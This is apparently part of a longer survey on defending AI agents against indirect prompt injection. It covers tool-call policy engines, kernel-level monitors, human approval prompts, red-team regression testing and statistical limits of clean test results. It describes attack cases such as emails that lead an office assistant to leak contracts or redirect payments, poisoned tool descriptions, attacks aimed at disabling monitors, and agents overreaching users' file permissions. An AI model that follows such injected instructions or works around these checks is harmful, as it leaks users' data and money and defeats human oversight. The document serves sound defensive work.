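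Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of how harmful the request is. In Meta's guide to LlamaFirewall, only AlignmentCheck protects against injections that merely redirect the agent's goal.

Training a classifier for one application can supply some of the missing context. *CAPTURE* (2025) generates attacks and harmless instructions that fit a particular subject, such as films or share prices, and includes trigger words in the harmless ones. It then trains a separate classifier for each of three subjects. Meta also recommends further training on an application's own data. A classifier trained on the company's mail might learn that suppliers often send invoices but seldom ask for contracts with other firms. It still could not distinguish the two identical emails about the lawyers.

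AlignmentCheck has more information because it can compare the assistant's behaviour with the employee's request. If the employee asked only for a summary, sending a contract is suspicious no matter how reasonable the email sounds. But if the employee told the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers need, sending the contract fits the request, and the judge would have to determine whether the supplier's story is true.

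## Checks on what the agent does

An action check runs after the model has read the email and proposed a tool call. It can stop the contract from leaving the company without determining whether the request to send it to the supplier's new lawyers is genuine. This works only if the company has written a suitable rule in advance and the check has access to enough of the call to apply it.

### Five checks on one tool call

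The Agent Governance Toolkit puts a policy engine between an agent and its tools. The engine is ordinary code with fixed rules, so a well-written email cannot persuade it. For the office assistant, the company might adopt this policy:

*The assistant may read mail, search files and send messages. A message to an outside address needs the employee's approval, and may never carry a file from the contracts folder.*

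Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes how the toolkit handles each call to an MCP tool. It runs five checks in order and denies the call at the first failure:

1. Is the tool on a list of forbidden tools?
2. If there is a list of permitted tools, is the tool on it?
3. Do the arguments match a forbidden pattern, such as a card number or a destructive command?
4. Has the agent used up its budget of calls?
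5. Does the tool need a person's approval, and has someone given it?

When the supplier's email misleads the assistant, its search for the contract passes all five checks, because the employee often needs such searches. The call to send the contract uses a permitted tool, so the checks can detect the attack only from the call's arguments. The built-in patterns do not cover contracts, so the third check denies the call only if the company has added its own rule about recipients and attachments.

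A message to an outsider without a contract reaches the fifth check. For this check, the developer can supply a short program that receives the tool's name and arguments. The program could approve internal mail automatically and ask the employee about the rest. If the developer supplies no program, the gateway blocks the call while it waits for approval. In Microsoft's sample code, the program approves a software deployment without asking anyone, yet the gateway gives the reason as "Approved by human reviewer". A log entry with those words therefore doesn't prove that a person reviewed the call.

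A check's position also affects what information it can access. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Shaw's own governance system at four positions: in the agent's code, in front of an MCP server, on the network and in a coding agent's pre-tool hook. The network check can access a request's destination but not the tool's definition, while the wrapper in the agent's code can access every argument but not the network destination. The other three positions matched the wrapper in all 1,865 possible comparisons in a run. For a handful of unusual inputs, however, one position never checked the policy, and under some settings the call went ahead.

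### The launch claim and the limitations page

Microsoft launched the toolkit in April 2026 as the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". The launch post matches each risk to a component, and for goal hijacking, the risk closest to prompt injection, it lists a classifier of the agent's intent. However, Microsoft states on its limitations page that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. The two statements are compatible only if "address" means limiting what a hijacked agent can do. That is useful, but a buyer could easily read the launch claim as a promise to prevent the hijacking.

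The toolkit also does not link permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Microsoft's example is an agent that may read a database and may post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Suppose an instruction hidden in a support ticket makes the agent post the customer list to a public channel:

| Step | What the engine checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | Database tool permitted, query harmless | Allow |
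| Post the result to a public channel | Slack tool permitted, no forbidden pattern | Allow |

When the engine checks the second call, it has no record that the text came from the first. Microsoft suggests searching outgoing text for personal data, which would catch card numbers but could miss a list of company names. It also suggests capping the number of calls, but this leak needs only two. The company could bar the agent from public channels, but that would also block some legitimate messages. In spring 2026 Microsoft was still working on rules for whole sequences of calls.

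The third gap is that every action is allowed by default when nobody has loaded a policy. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds a less obvious version, in which a developer registers a tool under an unexpected name and a rule against the original name no longer applies. A strict mode, which denies anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow, helps with both, but not with a valid policy that allows too much, which Microsoft lists among the remaining risks.

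Even a good policy offers little protection if the agent can change or bypass it. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that the toolkit's engine runs inside the agent's own process, so code running there could change the rules or call a tool directly. This is a risk for coding agents, which, unlike the office assistant, have a tool for running code.

### What zero violations measures

In an internal test, Microsoft gave 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, to an agent whose safety rules were written only in its instructions. Microsoft reports a violation rate of 26.67%, which could mean 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts or 16 of all 60. Its comment that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded suggests the first. The promise of "zero policy violations" in the launch post is about a different use of the toolkit, training agents by reinforcement learning.

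A policy engine can reduce policy violations to zero without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose 100 hostile emails reach the assistant and the model follows 40 of them. In 30 cases it proposes a forbidden call, which the engine denies, and in the other 10 it carries out the attack with permitted calls. The engine has let through no violations, the ASR per email is 10%, and the model was fooled 40% of the time. If the policy permitted everything, there would still be no violations, but the ASR would be 40%.

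A count of zero violations therefore shows that the engine applies its rules. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for another policy engine, which blocks prohibited actions caused by an injection but does not protect the agent's reasoning.

### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Some research systems try to close the gap that the Slack example exposes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

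The monitor records which sources the agent used to make each file. A new file inherits the recorded history of all its inputs. This keeps restricted sources in the record, though it doesn't prove that the agent copied restricted material into the file. The monitor then compares each proposed action with the user's original instruction and blocks the action if it violates the instruction or if the record is incomplete.

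The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 120 malicious runs each. Without the monitor, the attacker's action went through in 52 of the Llama runs and 58 of the Qwen runs. With the monitor, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When the researchers removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it detected 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69. The approach also needs thorough records. When part of the record was missing, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%.

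*Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that generates a policy from the user's request and updates its state after every completed call. When it denies a call, it reports to the agent which argument failed and why. This feedback may prompt a misled agent to return to the user's task.

### Scanning tool descriptions

An attacker who controls a tool's description can influence the model before it proposes any call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit therefore has a scanner that checks the names, descriptions and argument formats of MCP tools for invisible characters, hidden comments, instructions aimed at the model and names that closely resemble those of other tools. *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* gives the example of a file-reading tool whose name has two letters swapped and whose description contains an instruction to leak files. Microsoft's package for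 .NET developers runs the scan at startup and, by default, stops the server from starting if it finds an unsafe description.

A supplier could also change a description after the company has approved it. To detect this, the scanner stores a fingerprint of each description and argument format and reports any difference at the next scan. A legitimate correction also changes the fingerprint, so someone has to review each report.

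The scanner reads only what a tool's publisher has written about the tool, so the fingerprint stays the same if a calendar connector keeps its description but starts copying appointments to an outside server. A clean result also doesn't mean that a tool is harmless. In one of Microsoft's examples, a tool described as executing arbitrary shell commands passes because its description hides nothing. The scanner could also flag a harmless link to a manual, since sample output in Microsoft's *MCP Scan CLI* suggests that it treats any web address in a description as a critical sign of data theft. Microsoft calls the scanner's report evidence for a security review, "not a certification".

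Scanning is itself risky because the scanner, by default, starts a local server to list its tools, which runs the server's code. Microsoft advises using a static mode for untrusted configurations, but that mode reads only the descriptions already in the file.

### Enforcing limits in the operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) proposes checking an agent's actions at this level. The proposed system, Argus, runs outside the agent's processes, so the agent can't easily switch it off.

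Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. Argus treats only the user's own text as a statement of the task, and derives the agent's permissions from it. The agent may read and change files in the folder and download packages from approved sites. If an injected instruction then makes the agent try to upload the user's cloud credentials, Argus records that one process has read a sensitive file and passed the data to another. When the second process tries to connect to an outside host, Argus holds the connection. The user never named that host, so a separate language model judges whether the task requires the connection. If not, Argus kills only the uploading process, and the agent can carry on with the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

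The researchers also built ORBIT, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands. It has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. The benchmark detects successful attacks by checking for the traces they leave, such as a particular file, and doesn't rely on Argus's alerts. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus | False alarms in 43 harmless scenarios |
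|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 12 |

These rates are shares of 111 scenarios and exclude 15 others in which the attacker tries to disable the monitor. The published rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9%, but it includes those 15, all of which Argus stopped. The rate without Argus excludes them, so the table uses 44.1% to make the two comparable. No attack on any of the models disabled Argus.

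Argus did best against attacks that ran commands. Leaks through web searches still succeeded in 60% to 80% of scenarios for every model except Opus, because at the level of system calls they look much like ordinary research. On GPT-5.1, Argus prevented the attack in 61.1% of the 126 scenarios, compared with 22.2% for DataSentinel, a filter that reads the incoming content. CaMeL, which restructures the agent to track data and restrict tool calls, prevented 54.8%, but the agent completed only 77.0% of its tasks, compared with 98.2% under Argus. The same team designed Argus and the benchmark, so its lead over CaMeL might not hold on other benchmarks.

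Argus runs only on Linux and suits coding agents better than the office assistant. If the assistant sends all its mail through one company server, the connection looks much the same at the kernel level whether the recipient is a colleague or an attacker, but a rule on the email tool can check the recipient's address.

### Asking a person

When no rule can settle a case, the employee can decide whether to allow the action. People who see many approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

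Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for making the automated check its default, but these caveats do not explain the decline within sessions as easily.

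The content of an approval prompt also affects how often people approve malicious requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests when the prompt only briefly described the action, and 24.2% when it also gave the user's original instruction, the file's history and the combined effect of the steps. With the fuller prompt, the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the benefit came from the extra facts, since a plain log of the same facts reduced approval of malicious requests to 32.5%. The study was too small to establish that the fuller prompt's better layout helped further.

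At 33 seconds each, reviewing 40 outgoing messages a day would take the employee 22 minutes. Many people avoid this work by switching off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts showed a command but not its effect.

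Standing rules could reduce the number of approval prompts, but only if people are willing to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. One group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people asked about every action, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The overreach came from the agent itself, not from an injection, though the approval decision is much the same.

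An attacker can also wear a reviewer down by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. If a reviewer catches 90% of malicious requests and the decisions are independent, ten requests give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) proposes an approval budget, which automatically denies further requests after a set number. The authors tested it only in simulation, with an assumed model of how reviewers tire.

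### After a filter has missed the email

Aljumaily and colleagues also measured how much a fixed rule helps once a real model has accepted an injection. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes each. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, respectively. A check that limited each agent to what its current task required let the attack through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of episodes, and it did not need to recognise injections to do so. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and stronger models would probably have proposed fewer bad calls.

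Checks with more precise rules stop more attacks. A list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of 33 attack variants, simple argument checks 18, more careful argument checks 6, and the task-based check 1. A list of permitted tools alone would have done little to protect the office assistant, because the assistant needs its email tool every day and the list would have to permit it.

The benefit of these checks also depends on the model. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With automatic review of its actions, the rate was 5.83%. Against the latest Claude models, attackers succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts even without permission checks or other added safeguards, which left very few successful attacks for a check to prevent.

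The action check in *LivePI* (2026) allows a call, blocks it or sends it to a person, depending on what the text filter found and whether the session has been exposed to untrusted content. The office assistant could use this check to require approval for any message to an outside recipient after it has read mail from a stranger, even if the filter flagged nothing.

The remaining attacks use only permitted actions. They can insert a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write, or change the account number on a payment the employee requested. To catch the changed number, the company needs a further rule that compares it with the supplier's details on file.

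## How test findings and live filters inform each other

A rule that compares account numbers protects the company only if someone has thought to write it. Testing can reveal the need for such a rule while the team can still remove a tool or change the design. Microsoft reports that its most expensive safety failures almost always began as design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough. Testing doesn't stop live attacks, however, and a filter or action check that runs on live traffic detects only what its developers built or trained it to recognise. Developers can use test findings to write new rules and add training examples, and testers can learn from live incidents about attacks they hadn't thought of.

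### One finding, from discovery to a live incident

Suppose a tester emails an invoice from a known supplier, with a new account number, to the office assistant's trial mailbox. When the test user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, it sends the money to the new account. The tester saves the email, the request and the log of tool calls so that colleagues can reproduce the failure.

Google keeps a catalogue of such findings for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace apps. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources for the catalogue: human testers, automated attacks, outside researchers whom Google rewards for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

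The company now has to choose a fix. It could let the assistant prepare payments but require a person to send them, which would work against any wording but make the assistant less useful. The model's developer could train the model to point out changed bank details. The company could also add the email to its filter's training data, but an honest supplier that has changed banks would send much the same message. The best fix is probably the rule that checks account numbers against the supplier's record.

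For other findings, the choice of fix may depend on speed. Gavish explains that Google can block a known attack pattern by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a classifier. Google also generates synthetic variants of each new attack, then retrains its classifiers on some and tests them on others. For filters that are language models, it revises their instructions.

The company then turns the finding into a regression test, which it reruns to check that the failure hasn't returned. The test uses the same email and request, and fails if any money goes to the new account. A second test checks that the assistant still pays an invoice with the correct number. Microsoft wants the engineers who build an agent to write and run such tests in RAMPART, and to treat a failure like any other bug.

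Before release, the tester also tries variants, such as putting the new account number in an attached PDF, sending it in a reply to an old conversation, or writing the email in another language. A filter rule that blocks a phrase from the original email might miss all three, but the check on the account number should stop them.

After release, the company monitors blocked payments, filter alarms and complaints from staff. The complaints matter because a filter retrained only on messages it had already flagged would learn little about the attacks it missed.

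Some months later, the finance team finds a payment to a stranger's account. According to the tool log, an earlier email had led the assistant to "correct" the supplier's bank details in the company's records, so the account number on the next invoice matched. The action check had worked as written, but the attacker had changed the record it relied on. None of the tester's variants could have revealed this because each was a single email. The company reproduces the incident in the trial mailbox, removes the assistant's permission to edit bank details, and adds the two-email sequence to its regression tests.

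### What a replayed attack can show

*From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial from the testing-software company Giskard, works through a small version of this cycle. A scan that generates new attacks runs nightly or weekly, the team replays the saved scenarios after a fix, and a handwritten regression test runs on every code change.

The example is a support bot for a fictional shop, with a deliberately weak system prompt. The bot failed two of three scenarios. In one, it followed an instruction hidden in text that a customer had pasted. In the other, a language model used as a judge flagged the bot's beauty-product recommendations as relying on stereotypes, although the customer had asked for products for women. The tutorial then adds rules to the system prompt to address both failures. On replay, the injection still worked. The pass rate rose from 33% to 67% only because the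 bot passed the beauty-product scenario, where the original verdict was debatable.

When a language model writes the attacks, Giskard's saved file contains the instructions for generating them but not their text, so each replay uses new wording. This can expose a fix that blocks only the old wording. However, the attack and the judge's verdict can both vary between runs, so a different result may not be due to the fix.

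The handwritten test avoids this problem by using a fixed attack and checking the answer with ordinary code. The revised bot passed it, even though the replay had shown that the bot would still follow an injection worded differently. The bot refused to summarise the customer's text, yet it also passed the check meant to confirm that it had done the customer's task, because that check required only an answer of more than 40 characters. Giskard acknowledges that a better check would look for the content of a good answer. The fixed test can reliably detect the return of one known failure, but it can't measure how well the fix works against other versions of the attack.

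### How OpenAI and Google update their agents

OpenAI's automated attacker found the resignation-letter attack on the Atlas browser agent. It tests each injection in a simulator, then revises it using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. Records of these attacks can also reveal weaknesses in the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context or other safeguards. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it observes in real use and put them through the same process. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after its December 2025 update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

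An early version of GPT-Red found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that resistance to direct injections of this type rose on a benchmark from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, which it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This is good evidence that OpenAI largely fixed a known weakness, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 resists other types of attack.

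Google's Chrome team tests its browser agent on malicious websites in an isolated environment. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), security researchers write the first attacks and language models expand on them. The team prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as through adverts or social media posts, and those that could do lasting harm. It measures the attack success rate when engineers change the agent, to detect changes that make it easier to attack. Chrome's automatic updates then deliver fixes quickly. Neither Parker nor Gavish gives the success rates.

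At Google DeepMind, runtime defences also helped to produce training data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected thousands of attacks that had worked on earlier versions of Gemini. The team needed a safe response to each attack, so they added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to expose private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then compared these responses with the user's request and removed any that still followed the injection. The team trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining examples and also used reinforcement learning.

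The trained model, Gemini 2.5, still benefited from the warning. In one test, attackers tried to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. The strongest attack against Gemini 2.5 succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations without the warning and 6.2% with it. The rate against the older Gemini 2.0 with the warning was 10.8%. In this scenario, most of the protection came from the runtime warning, and training added a little.

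### Using red-team runs as a runtime memory

A filter can also use test findings without retraining. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, August 2026) presents an automated attacker, TrajRed, and a runtime defence, TrajGuard, which uses a memory of TrajRed's most successful runs.

TrajRed starts with six attack templates and trains a language model to adapt them to each task. It learns from partial success as well as complete success. For each of the attacker's goals, the researchers list the tool calls needed to reach it, and score the agent's progress as:

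progress = M / K

The progress score is M/K, where K is the number of calls on the list and M is how many of them the agent makes in order, counting from the first. In one example, the attacker wanted the agent to copy messages from every Slack channel to an outside website, which took six calls. A fixed template got the agent through the first five, so the score was 5/6, or 0.83, although the attack failed. TrajRed trains its attacking model to prefer wording that scores higher.

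TrajGuard summarises the runs that went furthest and gives the summaries to a separate language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which acts as a judge. The judge scores the text a tool returns before the agent reads it, and each tool call before it runs. A risk score of 0.75 or more ends the run, while a score from 0.35 up to 0.75 only creates a record. For the office assistant, one summary might describe a run in which an invoice led to a search for contracts and then a message to an outsider. The judge might then detect the same sequence when a calendar invitation starts it.

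The researchers tested a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on AgentDojo. They used 559 pairs of user task and attacker goal to train the attacker and build the memory, and another 141 for testing. The table gives the ASR as a share of attacked test cases, averaged across the four environments. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack. AdvAgent is an earlier automated attacker.

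| Defence | ASR, TrajRed | ASR, AdvAgent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 34.9% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 27.1% | 42.8% |
| Injection detector | 6.4% | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.7% |

TrajGuard stopped every attack in the table with little loss in the agent's usefulness, while the detector roughly halved the number of tasks completed. TrajGuard's memory contained only TrajRed's runs, so it can't have stopped AdvAgent simply by recalling stored attacks.

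However, it isn't clear that the memory made the difference, because Zhu and Yang did not test the judge without it. These attacks may have been easy for the judge to identify anyway, since checking only the incoming text was enough to reduce TrajRed's ASR to zero, and moving the blocking threshold anywhere between 0.55 and 0.95 did not change the ASR.

The test cases also resembled the training cases because TrajRed used the same six templates for both, although the researchers put different pairs of task and goal in each set. They left testing against attackers who know about the defence to future work. It is also uncertain how much the defence reduces the agent's usefulness, because the paper gives the undefended agent's completion rate as 54.0% in this comparison and 30.8% in another, without explaining the difference.

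### When the same attacks build and grade a filter

If a company trains a filter on the attacks it found in testing and then grades the filter on those same attacks, the score mostly measures how well the filter memorized them. Setting aside a random tenth of the attacks for grading doesn't solve the problem, because variants of one attack can end up in both the training set and the grading set.

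In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) tested a small classifier on a synthetic collection of 5,441 attacks and harmless prompts. It scored 100% when the collection was split randomly into training and test sets, but 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then trained the same kind of classifier without encoded attacks, attacks divided into parts or attacks in other languages, and included all three in the test. Its accuracy was 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that a filter would get by labelling every prompt an attack.

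Adding 24 examples of the encoded and divided attacks to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those types and harmless prompts. But on another test set, the share of harmless encoded texts that it correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Its training data included encoded attacks but no harmless encoded text, so it learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of an attack. A company that made the same quick repair after a red-team finding, then retested the filter only with attacks, would miss this damage. It needs to add harmless examples in the same format to both the training data and the test.

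Classifiers can also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using 18 datasets, and compared ordinary testing with a method that leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time. Ordinary testing overstated AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were dataset-dependent shortcuts.

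Even a filter's developer may not know which attacks the filter was trained on. *Gate AI* (2026) argues that the language models underlying modern filters were almost certainly trained on text that includes well-known public test sets. It proposes testing on attack patterns created after that training ended.

### Held-out attacks, outside testers and fresh attacks

A stricter test excludes whole families of attacks from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four families and reports that its filter caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the excluded family, with no false positives. This is far better than Akhi's result, but all four families try to extract a system prompt, so the excluded one may closely resemble the others.

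Developers can measure that resemblance. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks whether each test prompt shares any run of 13 words with the training data, and how close its meaning is to that of the most similar training prompt. The second check matters because two versions of one attack can have few words in common. Google's Workspace team also tests its classifiers on examples that weren't in their training data, but Gavish doesn't mention excluding whole families.

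OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, it left one dataset from each broad type of task, and all coding by agents, out of the training. The model's resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since OpenAI says noise in the tests can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

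Separate teams help because the engineer who wrote the account-number rule is likely to test the cases the rule was meant to cover. Microsoft's plan for engineers to write their own tests works well for known failures, and the company intends RAMPART to complement a dedicated red team. Google offers outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious flaws in Chrome's security boundaries. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers on a paper about a large public competition to attack agents.

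Attacks from outsiders can become dated too. After correcting one grading error, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from a 2025 competition, but the competitors had written those attacks for earlier models. A developer therefore needs new attacks after each fix. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The 94.6% rate in the calendar scenario came from new attacks designed for Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's resistance.

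Once a company has used a set of attacks to improve a filter, those attacks can still serve as regression tests, but they are no longer an independent measure of the filter. Testers have to find new attacks to evaluate the next version.

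## What a passed test leaves uncovered

Suppose the testers find new attacks, and the next version of the office assistant resists all of them. The company then knows how the assistant handled those attacks on the day of the test, but not how it would handle variations on them or classes of attack that the test left out. The result may also stop applying once someone changes the assistant's model, tools, prompt or data sources.

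### Classes that nobody tested

The *Technical Blog* of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes gaps of this kind in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. CAISI staff added three attacker goals that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, sending user data out in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent, which ran on a Claude model from October 2024, to pursue all three. A developer who had relied on AgentDojo's standard tests would not have known about these weaknesses.

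Even combined, benchmarks can leave most types of attack untested. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent and the jailbreak collection HarmBench together cover six of them. No two of these benchmarks share a cell, so their results can't be checked against each other. Companies' private tests may cover more.

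*SoK* (2026), a survey from October, divides injections into six classes by how they subvert the model. The agent benchmarks commonly used to test defences, including AgentDojo, cover only two to four of the six. Attackers who face a live defence tend to favour the classes that benchmarks don't cover.

A large collection of attacks can still be narrow. The 208,095 different attacks in LLMail-Inject, which came from a public competition, all target an email assistant. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares such collections on nine dimensions, including how the attacker delivers the text. StepJack, a newer benchmark, splits each attack across several pieces of content, and the attack works only when the agent processes them together. The two emails that corrupted the supplier's bank details worked in a similar way.

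### New versions of a tested attack

CAISI also tested the same agent on goals that AgentDojo already covered. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in the workspace environment, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about a company's systems.

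Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate, from 57% with one try to 80% with 25, on a set of five attacker goals. Developers have replaced that model several times since, but newer research on small open models finds a similar gap between old attacks and new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. With Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to the defence.

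### Changes after the test

Connecting an assistant to a new calendar can make a company's test results obsolete, because the calendar opens an attack route that no test has covered. Smaller changes can also matter. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' stored memories, found that removing a tool the model had never called changed which action it chose. In another case, a tool returned the message "Task complete" and the model stopped before leaking anything. The test would have recorded the model as safe, but a different message might have let the attack finish.

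Results in the same study differed greatly between models. GPT-5.1 and three other OpenAI models acted on a malicious instruction in their memory and leaked data in at least nine of ten runs, while several Claude models didn't keep the instruction in memory. A company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore become vulnerable without changing anything else.

The company may not know that the model has changed. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers don't always publish a list of changes when they update a hosted model, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Developers who took part in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described systems that got better or worse after a provider's update, although their own code, prompts and tools had not changed. A test that runs on every code change, as RAMPART's can, won't run when only the provider's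 model changes. The company also needs to run its tests on a schedule and record the model version used for each result.

### What zero successes can mean

Suppose the team sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each email has an independent probability p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

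p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true success rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such tests would have found a successful attack. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave a shortcut for the same calculation in medicine in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They advised surgeons who had seen no cases of a complication in n operations to take 3/n as the maximum risk, provided n is more than 30.

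The table's last column gives the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 independent tries if the true success rate were at the upper bound.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

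The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If the team sent 30 different emails ten times each, and the assistant always reacts the same way to a given email, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. Missed successes also raise the bound. If the detector catches only 70% of successful attacks, the bound after 300 clean results is about 1.4%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the 300 in the test. If the team drew those at random from a collection of templates, it has learned about that collection but very little about an attacker who writes an email for this company and revises it after each failure.

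*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.02%. However, that bound assumes independent attacks, and the attacker developed later attacks from earlier ones. The test also counted only secrets leaked in an answer, so an attack that made an assistant pay the wrong account would not have counted as a failure.

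Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, p and half of p. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is about 0.07, so the odds fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. With p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, so a clean result provides hardly any evidence. A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size can therefore be strong evidence against common failures but not against rare ones.

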